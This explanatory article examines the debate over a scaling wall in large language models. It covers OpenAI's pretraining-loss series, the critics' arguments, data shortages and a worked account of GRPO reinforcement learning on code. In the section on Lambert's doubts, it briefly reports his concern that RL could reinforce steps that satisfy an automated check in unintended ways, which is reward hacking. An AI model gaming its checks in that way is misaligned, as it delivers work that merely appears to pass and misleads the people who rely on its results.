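# Reinforcement Learning on Code and the Debate over a Scaling Wall in Deep Learning

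## What the dispute over a scaling wall is about

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers fit it to text until it can continue almost any passage. Since about 2020, the main way to improve these models has been scaling, which means training larger networks on more text, with more chips running for longer. Since 2022, critics have warned of a scaling wall, a point beyond which more computation no longer produces useful gains. AI companies and many researchers answer that computation can be used for things other than ever larger models, above all for trial-and-error training on programming tasks, where a machine can check the result. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because people use the word "wall" to mean quite different things.

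### Where the computation goes

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and code, which produces the base model. They then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The third use of compute is inference, which means running the finished model. Inference compute grows when the model reasons at length before answering, makes several attempts, or runs as several agents in parallel. A developer pays for pretraining and RL once per model, and for inference with every question.

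These three expenses depend on one another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 that pretraining creates a model's abilities, while RL, finetuning and prompting mostly draw them out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that a better pretrained model learns faster in later training because it makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas. If they are right, a stall in pretraining would eventually slow RL as well.

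### The scaling law

In pretraining, developers watch the loss, or log-perplexity: the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token, on text held back from training. Lower is better. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his collaborators at OpenAI reported that loss falls along a regular curve as developers scale up. A common form of the curve is

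L = L∞ + kC^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the computation, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to measured training runs. L∞ is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, kC^(−α), is the reducible loss.

If α = 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the computation, roughly a million. If a model has a loss of 1.0 and the floor is 0.5, three successive tenfold increases in computation bring the loss to 0.946, 0.897 and 0.854. The gains shrink from 0.054 to 0.048 to 0.043. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, and a slightly smaller gain from the latest tenfold increase is consistent with it. A wall in pretraining would appear as measured losses that stay above the curve.

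The floor makes such a departure hard to spot. If the floor were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the first tenfold increase would lower the loss only from 1.0 to 0.978, and the curve would look nearly flat. Pachocki concedes, in a caveat reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, that OpenAI does not know where the floor is. He expects that near the floor, smaller falls in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening loss curve would be poor evidence either way, since it would fit both a stall and rapid progress.

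### Three claims under one word

The simplest claim is that more computation no longer lowers a model's loss, or lowers it much less than the fitted curve implies. The usual explanation is a shortage of data, because a larger model needs more text and the supply of good new text is finite. Loss measurements can settle the claim about loss, at least for the company that holds them. OpenAI's published figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its recent models.

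A second claim is that the loss keeps falling but useful ability does not improve with it. The average loss over all tokens can fall while a model still fails at the things people need. The link between loss and ability is certainly loose. Pachocki notes in the same list of caveats that step-by-step reasoning greatly raises what a model can do without lowering its loss at all. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured this effect for reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. At a fixed base-model loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of these models (95% interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether the result transfers to the closed models of the leading companies. Still, it suggests that ability can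 rise while the loss stays the same, so a wall in the first sense need not stop all progress.

Ability can also improve in jumps. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that two models from the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, were only incrementally better than their predecessors but crossed a threshold that made much harder coding problems workable. If progress comes in such jumps, a year of little progress on useful tasks is weak evidence of a wall.

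The third claim is that the next gain will cost more than anyone will pay, even if the scaling law holds and ability keeps improving with it. This depends on chip prices, revenue and investors' patience as well as on the scaling curve, and outsiders can easily mistake it for a technical limit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, describes how companies stopped enlarging their pretraining runs after 2024 and how headlines declared scaling dead. It attributes the change to a limited supply of chips and to cheaper ways of turning computation into performance. A company that gets more performance per dollar from RL than from larger pretraining runs will stop enlarging them whether or not the scaling law still holds.

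Many sceptics make a further claim, that scaling will never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across intellectual work. Models could improve for decades and still fall short of that. In March 2025 Lrytas' *DI mokslininkai skeptiškai vertina tai, kad šiuolaikiniai modeliai padės sukurti bendrąjį dirbtinį* (2025) reported a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which about 76% of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would reach AGI. The question did not cover whether gains would end. Failure to reach AGI could still limit further gains by making them harder to finance. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, quoted in Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, holds that only AGI could justify the current investments.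 If he is right and models level off at "very useful", cost would become a barrier to further scaling.

### The sceptics and their reasons

The phrase goes back to *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 Nautilus essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He argued that Kaplan's curves measure how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension. He also argued that the scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, like Moore's law, the decades-long trend in chip production that arguably began to slow. He cited results on models larger than GPT-3, where scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper that found larger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. Most of this concerns the second claim, but the comparison with Moore's law is a warning about the first.

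His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rule-following of ordinary software. He cited as evidence the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest to play a dungeon game that generates a new map every time, so memorising the map doesn't help. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

The argument that prediction is not comprehension does not depend on any particular model, but the evidence about reasoning depends on the models tested, which were of GPT-3's generation. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the 2026 panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) counts mathematics and software development among the fields that AI is already transforming, though people had believed them beyond its reach. It is arguable how far this refutes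 Marcus, because a model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is relying on a symbolic machine, and RL on code trains it to do that.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. His present case is mostly economic. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, posted on 13 November, Marcus (2026) argues that training keeps getting more expensive, that inference is also expensive, and that companies with similar methods and data can compete only by cutting prices. He allows that reliability may be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) took the fall in technology shares as a sign that the bubble had popped, and stressed that the chipmaker Nvidia was unlikely to keep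 financing so much of the industry. Share prices affect what investors will pay for the next model but are not evidence of what that model could do.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, objects to the design of the models. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left, as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. A language model learns by predicting raw data token by token. LeCun wants a system that first compresses what it observes into an abstract state, discarding irrelevant detail, and then makes its predictions there. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and apply the lessons to new situations. One early version, V-JEPA 2, let a robot follow commands to move objects it had not seen before. The underlying complaint is about how much experience machines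 need, which Transformer illustrates with driving: a learner in Florida must log 50 supervised hours, while the model in Waymo's cars (which is not a language model) has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. LeCun could be right about all of this even if the loss of language models kept falling as predicted.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In 2025 he said that the scale had become so big that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He would still use large amounts of computation, but he doubts that scaling up the same recipe remains the best use of it.

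Sara Hooker's reason is that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability. Her essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling" describes small models overtaking large ones thanks to better training. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), which says it was written by Anthropic's model Claude, gives the example of Llama 3 8B. That model outscored Falcon 180B a year after Falcon appeared, with about one twenty-second of the parameters. The example is evidence against judging models by their parameter count, but weaker evidence against judging them by the computation used, since a developer can also spend computation on training a small model for longer.

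Hooker also sat on the AI100 panel. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel found in November 2026 that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects progress to come now from better algorithms, models of modest size and letting models reason for longer. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, so on this point the panel and the laboratories expect much the same thing. The panel even says that if the pace of the last five years continues, the next five should surprise people just as much.

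### The laboratories' case

In 2021, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that computers able to think and read legal documents were a few years away. Pachocki now makes the argument more fully. He says each large improvement in prediction brought abilities that nobody had designed: coherent paragraphs with GPT-2, learning from a few examples with GPT-3, productive step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4, and, more recently, advanced work in mathematics and cybersecurity. He sees no reason for the pattern to end.

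In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi accepts the correlation but questions what causes it. Everything about these models improves over time, so it is hard to know how much of a leap in mathematics came from a lower loss and how much from the rest of the training. The objection is fair, and comparing successive models isn't enough to resolve it.

Altman endorsed Pachocki's post and hopes for common limits on development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026, and Pachocki links to it in support of shared safeguards. People who expected a wall soon would have little reason to ask for limits. But Altman and Amodei also run companies whose value depends on continued progress, so their confidence should not count for much on its own. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told The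 Guardian, as Landymore reports, that a wall is a "clear possibility" because an unforeseen problem might be hard to solve quickly, though he thinks a wall is the less likely outcome.

### The argument from code

Programming matters here because it connects all three uses of computation, and because AI research itself consists largely of programming. The argument that RL on code can carry progress past a wall needs five premises:

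1. Tests supply cheap and reliable rewards.
2. Gains continue as developers spend more computation on RL.
3. Inference compute extends those gains to harder tasks.
4. The gains carry beyond code.
5. Better coding speeds up AI research, and with it the next generation of models.

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, 2025), Nathan Lambert raised doubts about both continued gains from RL and the reliability of its rewards. He wrote that the optimistic case depends entirely on RL being able to learn from ever harder tasks. At the time, models produced 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer during training on mathematics and code, and the tasks that people hoped to train on next would need 1 million to 100 million. A test of one short program gives a clear signal soon after the attempt, but when a very long attempt gets a single verdict at the end, it is hard to tell which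 steps earned it. Lambert feared that training would reinforce steps that satisfy the check in ways nobody intended.

Developers have since built their methods around long RL runs. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its model MAI-Thinking-1 for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Log-linear means each doubling of the training adds about the same number of points. Even where the second premise holds, equal gains therefore require ever more training, as they do in pretraining.

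OpenAI's Deep Research generates millions of tokens per query. Lambert thought that RL had made its model more reliable at single steps, such as running a search or writing a short program, and that prompting and a longer run combined these steps into the long task. If so, extra inference compute can let a model do tasks well beyond those it trained on, provided that errors do not accumulate. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, whom Lrytas cites, doubted in 2025 that longer thinking would be enough to reach AGI.

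The fourth premise worried Lambert most. RL needs many attempts at similar problems, which are easy to run in software. A laboratory experiment or a business strategy may take days to yield a result, and nobody can run thousands of copies side by side. Even within computing, there is a gap between checkable tasks and ordinary work. Citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* in November 2026 that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can do, because benchmarks favour problems that a machine can mark.

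In a statement of the fifth premise that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak says that a lower loss means a better model, clever ideas lower the loss, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. Pachocki thinks that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could follow as soon as 2027. However, OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its models' loss during 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computation, and only partly to automation, in a footnote that The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises.

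The argument can be partly right. If the first three premises are true and the fourth is false, models keep improving at programming and perhaps mathematics, but improve little at most other work. The fifth premise matters most for cost. If it is true, better methods could lower the cost of each gain faster than the scaling curve raises it. Otherwise, each further gain still requires a multiple of the previous computation, which is the strongest point made by critics who focus on money.

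## Pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2: whether it stalled

The belief that pretraining had stalled spread in November 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was reliably better at coding. Days later, Bloomberg wrote that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Both outlets relied on unnamed insiders, who judged the models by what they could do. Nobody published Orion's loss, so the reports did not show whether it had departed from the scaling curve.

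Sutskever offered an explanation that December in a talk at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He compared data to a fossil fuel because there is only one internet, even as chips and algorithms keep improving. In *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, Dean Ball, who co-hosts a podcast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, took Sutskever to mean that pretraining was ending because the internet data had run out. Lambert, their guest, pointed out that Sutskever had said pretraining *as we know it* would end, which leaves open the possibility of another kind of pretraining.

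Pablo Villalobos and his colleagues at Epoch AI had already estimated in 2022 that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised their estimate to about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human-written text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. They moved the date later partly because other researchers had found that well-filtered web pages work about as well as books and other curated text, and that a model can train on the same text several times with little harm.

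OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and within seven weeks announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer service that July. In *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that*, Lee (2025) argued that GPT-4.5 showed both the power and the limits of pretrained models. The model OpenAI named GPT-5 followed in August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it very likely used less training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training (all training after pretraining, including RL) on a smaller model.

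A model that costs 30 times as much to use and is withdrawn within months suggests a cost barrier. Until Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026, outsiders could not check whether the loss had also stopped falling.

### OpenAI's loss figures

The series covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. For each one, OpenAI measured the base model's log-perplexity on its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. Private code is useful here because public test questions, or close copies of them, tend to end up in training data, and a model can then score well from memory. According to Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, the GPT-4.5 team already preferred the loss on OpenAI's internal code to public benchmarks.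 Since OpenAI used this kind of test before it had this chart, it is less likely that the company chose the measure to make its results look good.

OpenAI states the losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the text of its post. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, gives four more. Press accounts of OpenAI's chart put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 0.76 and an unreleased internal model at about 0.73. The table's last column converts each loss L into e^(−L), the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token.

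| Base model of | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 0.40 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 0.42 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Internal model | about 0.73 | 0.48 |

A rise from 0.40 to 0.47 compounds over a passage, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Over 100 tokens, which is a few lines of code, a fall of 0.15 in the loss makes the actual text e^15 times as probable, or about three million times. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, and a program using GPT-6.2's predictions could store OpenAI's code in about 16% less space than one using GPT-4's.

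In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This multiple depends heavily on how one draws the lines. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article that an AI wrote under human review.

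Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the 2026 rate, but would take nearly three years at the earlier rate.

### Two readings of the flat years

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as confirming his 2025 argument that pretraining was still improving and had merely become boring next to RL. thezvi sees in the same chart little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a huge leap to GPT-6.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

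These readings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI probably didn't intend several models in the flat stretch to lower the loss. GPT-4o and o1 both stand at about 0.904, and o3 at 0.902. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. If OpenAI made its reasoning models by applying RL to a base model it already had, we would expect nearly identical values, and the three together would amount to roughly one measurement of pretraining.

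GPT-4.5 was the clear attempt at a much larger pretraining run, and it lowered the loss from about 0.91 to 0.876. That drop was less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which fits the disappointment inside OpenAI, but smaller gains are expected under the scaling law. The problem was that OpenAI couldn't offer the model cheaply. On thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI took more than a year to get back to that loss in its main line of models. At the launch of GPT-5.5, Pachocki called recent AI progress "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

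Anthropic's record makes a general limit less plausible. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies drew on much the same internet and bought similar chips, so a general limit on pretraining should have slowed both. But Anthropic's progress was also uneven. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, even though the later ones were more capable.

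### Whether the measurement misleads

thezvi reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve to be a measurement artefact. thezvi himself doubts it but allows that it is possible. There are several ways in which it could happen, and they would distort different parts of the curve.

One possible explanation for the flat stretch is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even when the model is no worse. If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and much of the flat stretch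 would be real improvement. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, the chart understates progress in 2023 and 2024. The switch cannot explain the fall in 2026, which came long afterwards.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits, so chance has a larger effect on the average loss. For example, if the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 2 and the set held only 100,000 independent tokens, the standard error would be about 0.006. The true error would be larger because real code repeats itself. An error of that size could account for the difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3, but it is far too small to explain the fall of 0.15 from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2. Every model is also tested on the same code, so a snapshot that happens to be hard is hard for all of them.

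The set's contents are a more serious concern than its size. Programming languages and libraries change, so a model with recent training data has an advantage on recent code. A developer can also lower the loss on code by adding more code to the training mix, even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code among the things laboratories still have to work out. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki concedes that a test on code is a poor measure of how capable early models like GPT-2 and GPT-3 were overall, but he defends the choice by saying that OpenAI relies on these numbers most. The series is therefore good evidence about how well OpenAI's models predict software, but weaker evidence about everything else.

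With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 and said this was close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The figures are directly comparable because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Suleyman suggests that other laboratories report bits per byte, which divides the loss by the length of the raw text to remove the effect of the tokenizer. A second team has therefore achieved a loss well below GPT-4.5's. This is only a partial check, because any feature of OpenAI's code that favours recent models would also favour MAI-2, and the two companies have long shared technology.

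Anthropic's curve is the better test because it uses different data. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change looks clearer at OpenAI partly because its curve was flatter in earlier years. This evidence supports a real acceleration in 2026 but leaves its size at OpenAI uncertain.

Tests of finished models give another reason for caution, because neither ECI nor METR's own capability index starts rising faster when OpenAI's loss begins to fall sharply. Either the loss exaggerates the change or something else had been raising the scores earlier. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers proposed the latter as a hypothesis. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, and improvement in that skill could have raised the scores during the years when the loss hardly changed. This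 idea fits the fact that o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss.

Some objections concern what the loss means for users. Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* say that a low score does not prove accuracy. Willison noted in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored somewhat below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, despite the leap in its base model. These are good reasons not to treat the loss as a measure of usefulness, but they do not bear on whether pretraining stalled. Kaplan mostly objects to using the loss as a common limit. Such a limit would give developers a reason to manipulate the loss, or to seek the same abilities through more RL, which would affect future figures more than those from 2022 to 2026.

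### What had held pretraining back

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted the loss against dates, so a fall could come from bigger runs, better methods or both. Outside estimates commonly put GPT-4.5's pretraining at about ten times the computation of GPT-4's. That tenfold increase multiplied the loss by 0.876/0.91, or 0.963. Even if the floor in the scaling law were zero, the assumption most favourable to scaling, going from 0.91 to 0.76 at that rate would take between four and five tenfold increases, or tens of thousands of times GPT-4's computation. No company has nearly enough chips for that. Unless GPT-4.5 was an unusually poor run, or the measurement makes the latest models look much better than they are, much of GPT-6.2's lower loss must come from better data or methods.

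This agrees with OpenAI's explanation, which credits both research and computation. Automation played a smaller part, though The Free Press Journal reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. According to The Decoder, Brockman described GPT-5.5 as the culmination of two years of research, so at least some of this work was under way during the flat stretch. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had fixed faults in its pretraining while working on a model code-named Shallotpeat, and had applied the fixes to a successor called Garlic. Outsiders have guessed that these models became GPT-5.2 and its immediate successors. If they are right, the timing fits thezvi's observation that the loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

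Training computation had meanwhile stopped growing at its old pace. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) to train. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. On the central estimate, OpenAI multiplied its training computation by nearly 70 in under three years. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. Even 10^26 is only about five times the central estimate for GPT-4, more than three years later, or between two and twelve times across Epoch's interval.

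So scaling paused largely because OpenAI did not try to continue it. The company had a limited supply of chips and used them for post-training and for models it could afford to run. Forecasters in 2025 expected the shortage to ease in 2026, when campuses of about one gigawatt for a single AI company, such as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were due for completion. The fall in OpenAI's loss came in the same year, but without figures for computation, nobody outside the company can say how much the new chips contributed.

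Data is harder to judge, because the laboratories keep their training sets secret. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) ran a small experiment with public text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model (its architecture, training procedure and settings) and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation. Switching recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were largely independent, so a newer recipe helped even with older text.

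This is because the 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held only about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, whereas collections from 2025 draw on scrapes of the whole web. The makers of the newer collections also train classifiers to pick out the text that improves a model most.

It is uncertain how far the ratio applies to frontier models. GPT-4 used about two million times the computation of the largest run in the experiment. Small models gain a lot from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits, a benefit that an experiment on small models cannot measure.

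If data matters anywhere near as much at full scale, a shortage would be a serious problem, and developers go through text quickly. Patel and Han say that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much text for their size as would give the best model for a fixed training budget. Companies do this because smaller models are cheaper to run, for customers and during RL. Laboratories add text written by other models, but the experiment did not test whether such text can replace new human writing. If it cannot, Patel and Han think the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no positive reason to expect this. OpenAI and Anthropic still lowered their models' loss in 2026, the first year of the period in which Villalobos and his colleagues expected developers to use up public human text.

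## How a model is trained by reinforcement learning on code

While OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed, the company was building its reasoning models with RL, starting with o1 in September 2024. OpenAI did not publish its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025 along with its model R1, and most public research on this kind of training builds on DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek used simple rules to assign rewards. An answer to a mathematics problem had to match the known answer, and a program had to pass its tests. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, with RL directly after pretraining. During RL, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

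Before R1, researchers had already trained models on the results of running the code those models wrote. The tutorial slides *Post-training Code LMs* list one such method from 2023 and another from 2024 that gave the model several turns at a problem. For R1, DeepSeek combined this idea with long reasoning before the answer and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses little compute to update the model from test results.

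### One training step

A training step begins with a problem. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of writing a function that takes two compass bearings and returns the smallest angle between them. The model writes, say, eight programs, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. The training software runs every program on a set of test cases inside a sandbox, an isolated computer where faulty code can do no damage. One test might use the bearings 350° and 10°, which are 20° apart, so a program that only subtracts one from the other returns 340 and fails. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

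Suppose two of the eight pass. GRPO compares each attempt (one complete try at the task) with the rest of its group by computing an advantage:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is the group's standard deviation. Here r̄ is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The rarer a result is within its group, the larger its advantage:

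| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The update then changes the model's parameters to make every token of a passing program more probable and every token of a failing program less probable, in proportion to the program's advantage. The advantages within a group add up to zero, so if all eight programs open with the same line, the changes to that line's probability cancel out, and the update acts where the programs differ.

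GRPO also limits how far a single update can go. For each token, the software computes ρ, the token's probability under the changed model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The update maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the two bounds. Sancaktar and colleagues set the bounds at 0.8 and 1.25. Once a token in a passing program has become 25% more probable, raising it further brings no benefit until the model writes new attempts.

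All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. If a correct program contains a pointless loop, the update reinforces the loop as well. These errors should mostly average out over many problems, but they make each update noisy.

### Problems that teach nothing

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the computation spent on that group. How often this happens depends on how hard the problem is. If the model has a probability p of passing, a group of G attempts contains both results with probability

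1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% when p is 0.5, 90% when p is 0.25, 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99, and less than 1% when p is 0.001. Sampling 16 attempts instead of eight at p = 0.01 raises the chance from 8% to 15% but takes twice the compute.

As the model improves, it starts to reliably solve problems it used to solve only sometimes, so the developer has to replace them with harder ones that it can still solve some of the time. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how Alibaba chose fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for one RL stage of its Qwen model. Each pair had to be absent from an earlier stage of training and as hard as possible without being beyond the model's ability,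 and together the pairs had to cover many subjects. Finding them took a lot of filtering and trial runs, and therefore much more computation than the small number of pairs suggests.

RL makes successful approaches more likely, so the model's attempts at a problem grow more alike. Researchers track this as a fall in entropy, the randomness in the model's choices. As entropy falls, more groups of attempts all get the same score, and the model is less likely to find a better approach.

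### A teacher that writes problems

Sancaktar and colleagues, most of them at Meta's FAIR laboratory, first checked whether more problems alone would help. They trained Qwen3-8B Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 25,000 real programming problems and separately on 81,000. Scores levelled off early both times, and the larger set did not raise them proportionally.

A stronger model, GPT-OSS 120B, then acts as a teacher. It reads a snippet of existing code for inspiration and writes a function, a description of it and some test inputs. Running the function on those inputs produces the correct outputs, so nobody needs to work them out by hand. A student model attempts the problem 32 times. The teacher then receives the pass rate and examples of good and bad solutions, and rewrites the problem. It might make the problem harder if more than 65% of attempts passed, or easier if none did.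 In one example, the problem was to count the ways to reach a total with dice, and the student passed seven times out of eight. When the teacher added a limit on the number of dice, the student passed only twice.

The teacher rewrites each problem over six rounds. After the researchers removed invalid and unsuitable problems, about four times as many remained as when they asked for the same number of unrelated problems.

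The researchers added 20,000 of these synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones and kept the total amount of training fixed, so each problem came up less often. All three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B) learned faster and scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B also scored higher on most parts of LiveCodeBench when trained on the mixture than when trained on the 81,000 real problems. Mathematics scores improved for Llama and the 32B model, but stayed level or fell slightly for Qwen3-8B. Training on synthetic problems alone roughly matched training on real ones on LiveCodeBench, though most of the gain came from the benchmark's easy questions and scores on the medium ones fell. Sancaktar and colleagues suspect that the synthetic set contained too many easy problems.

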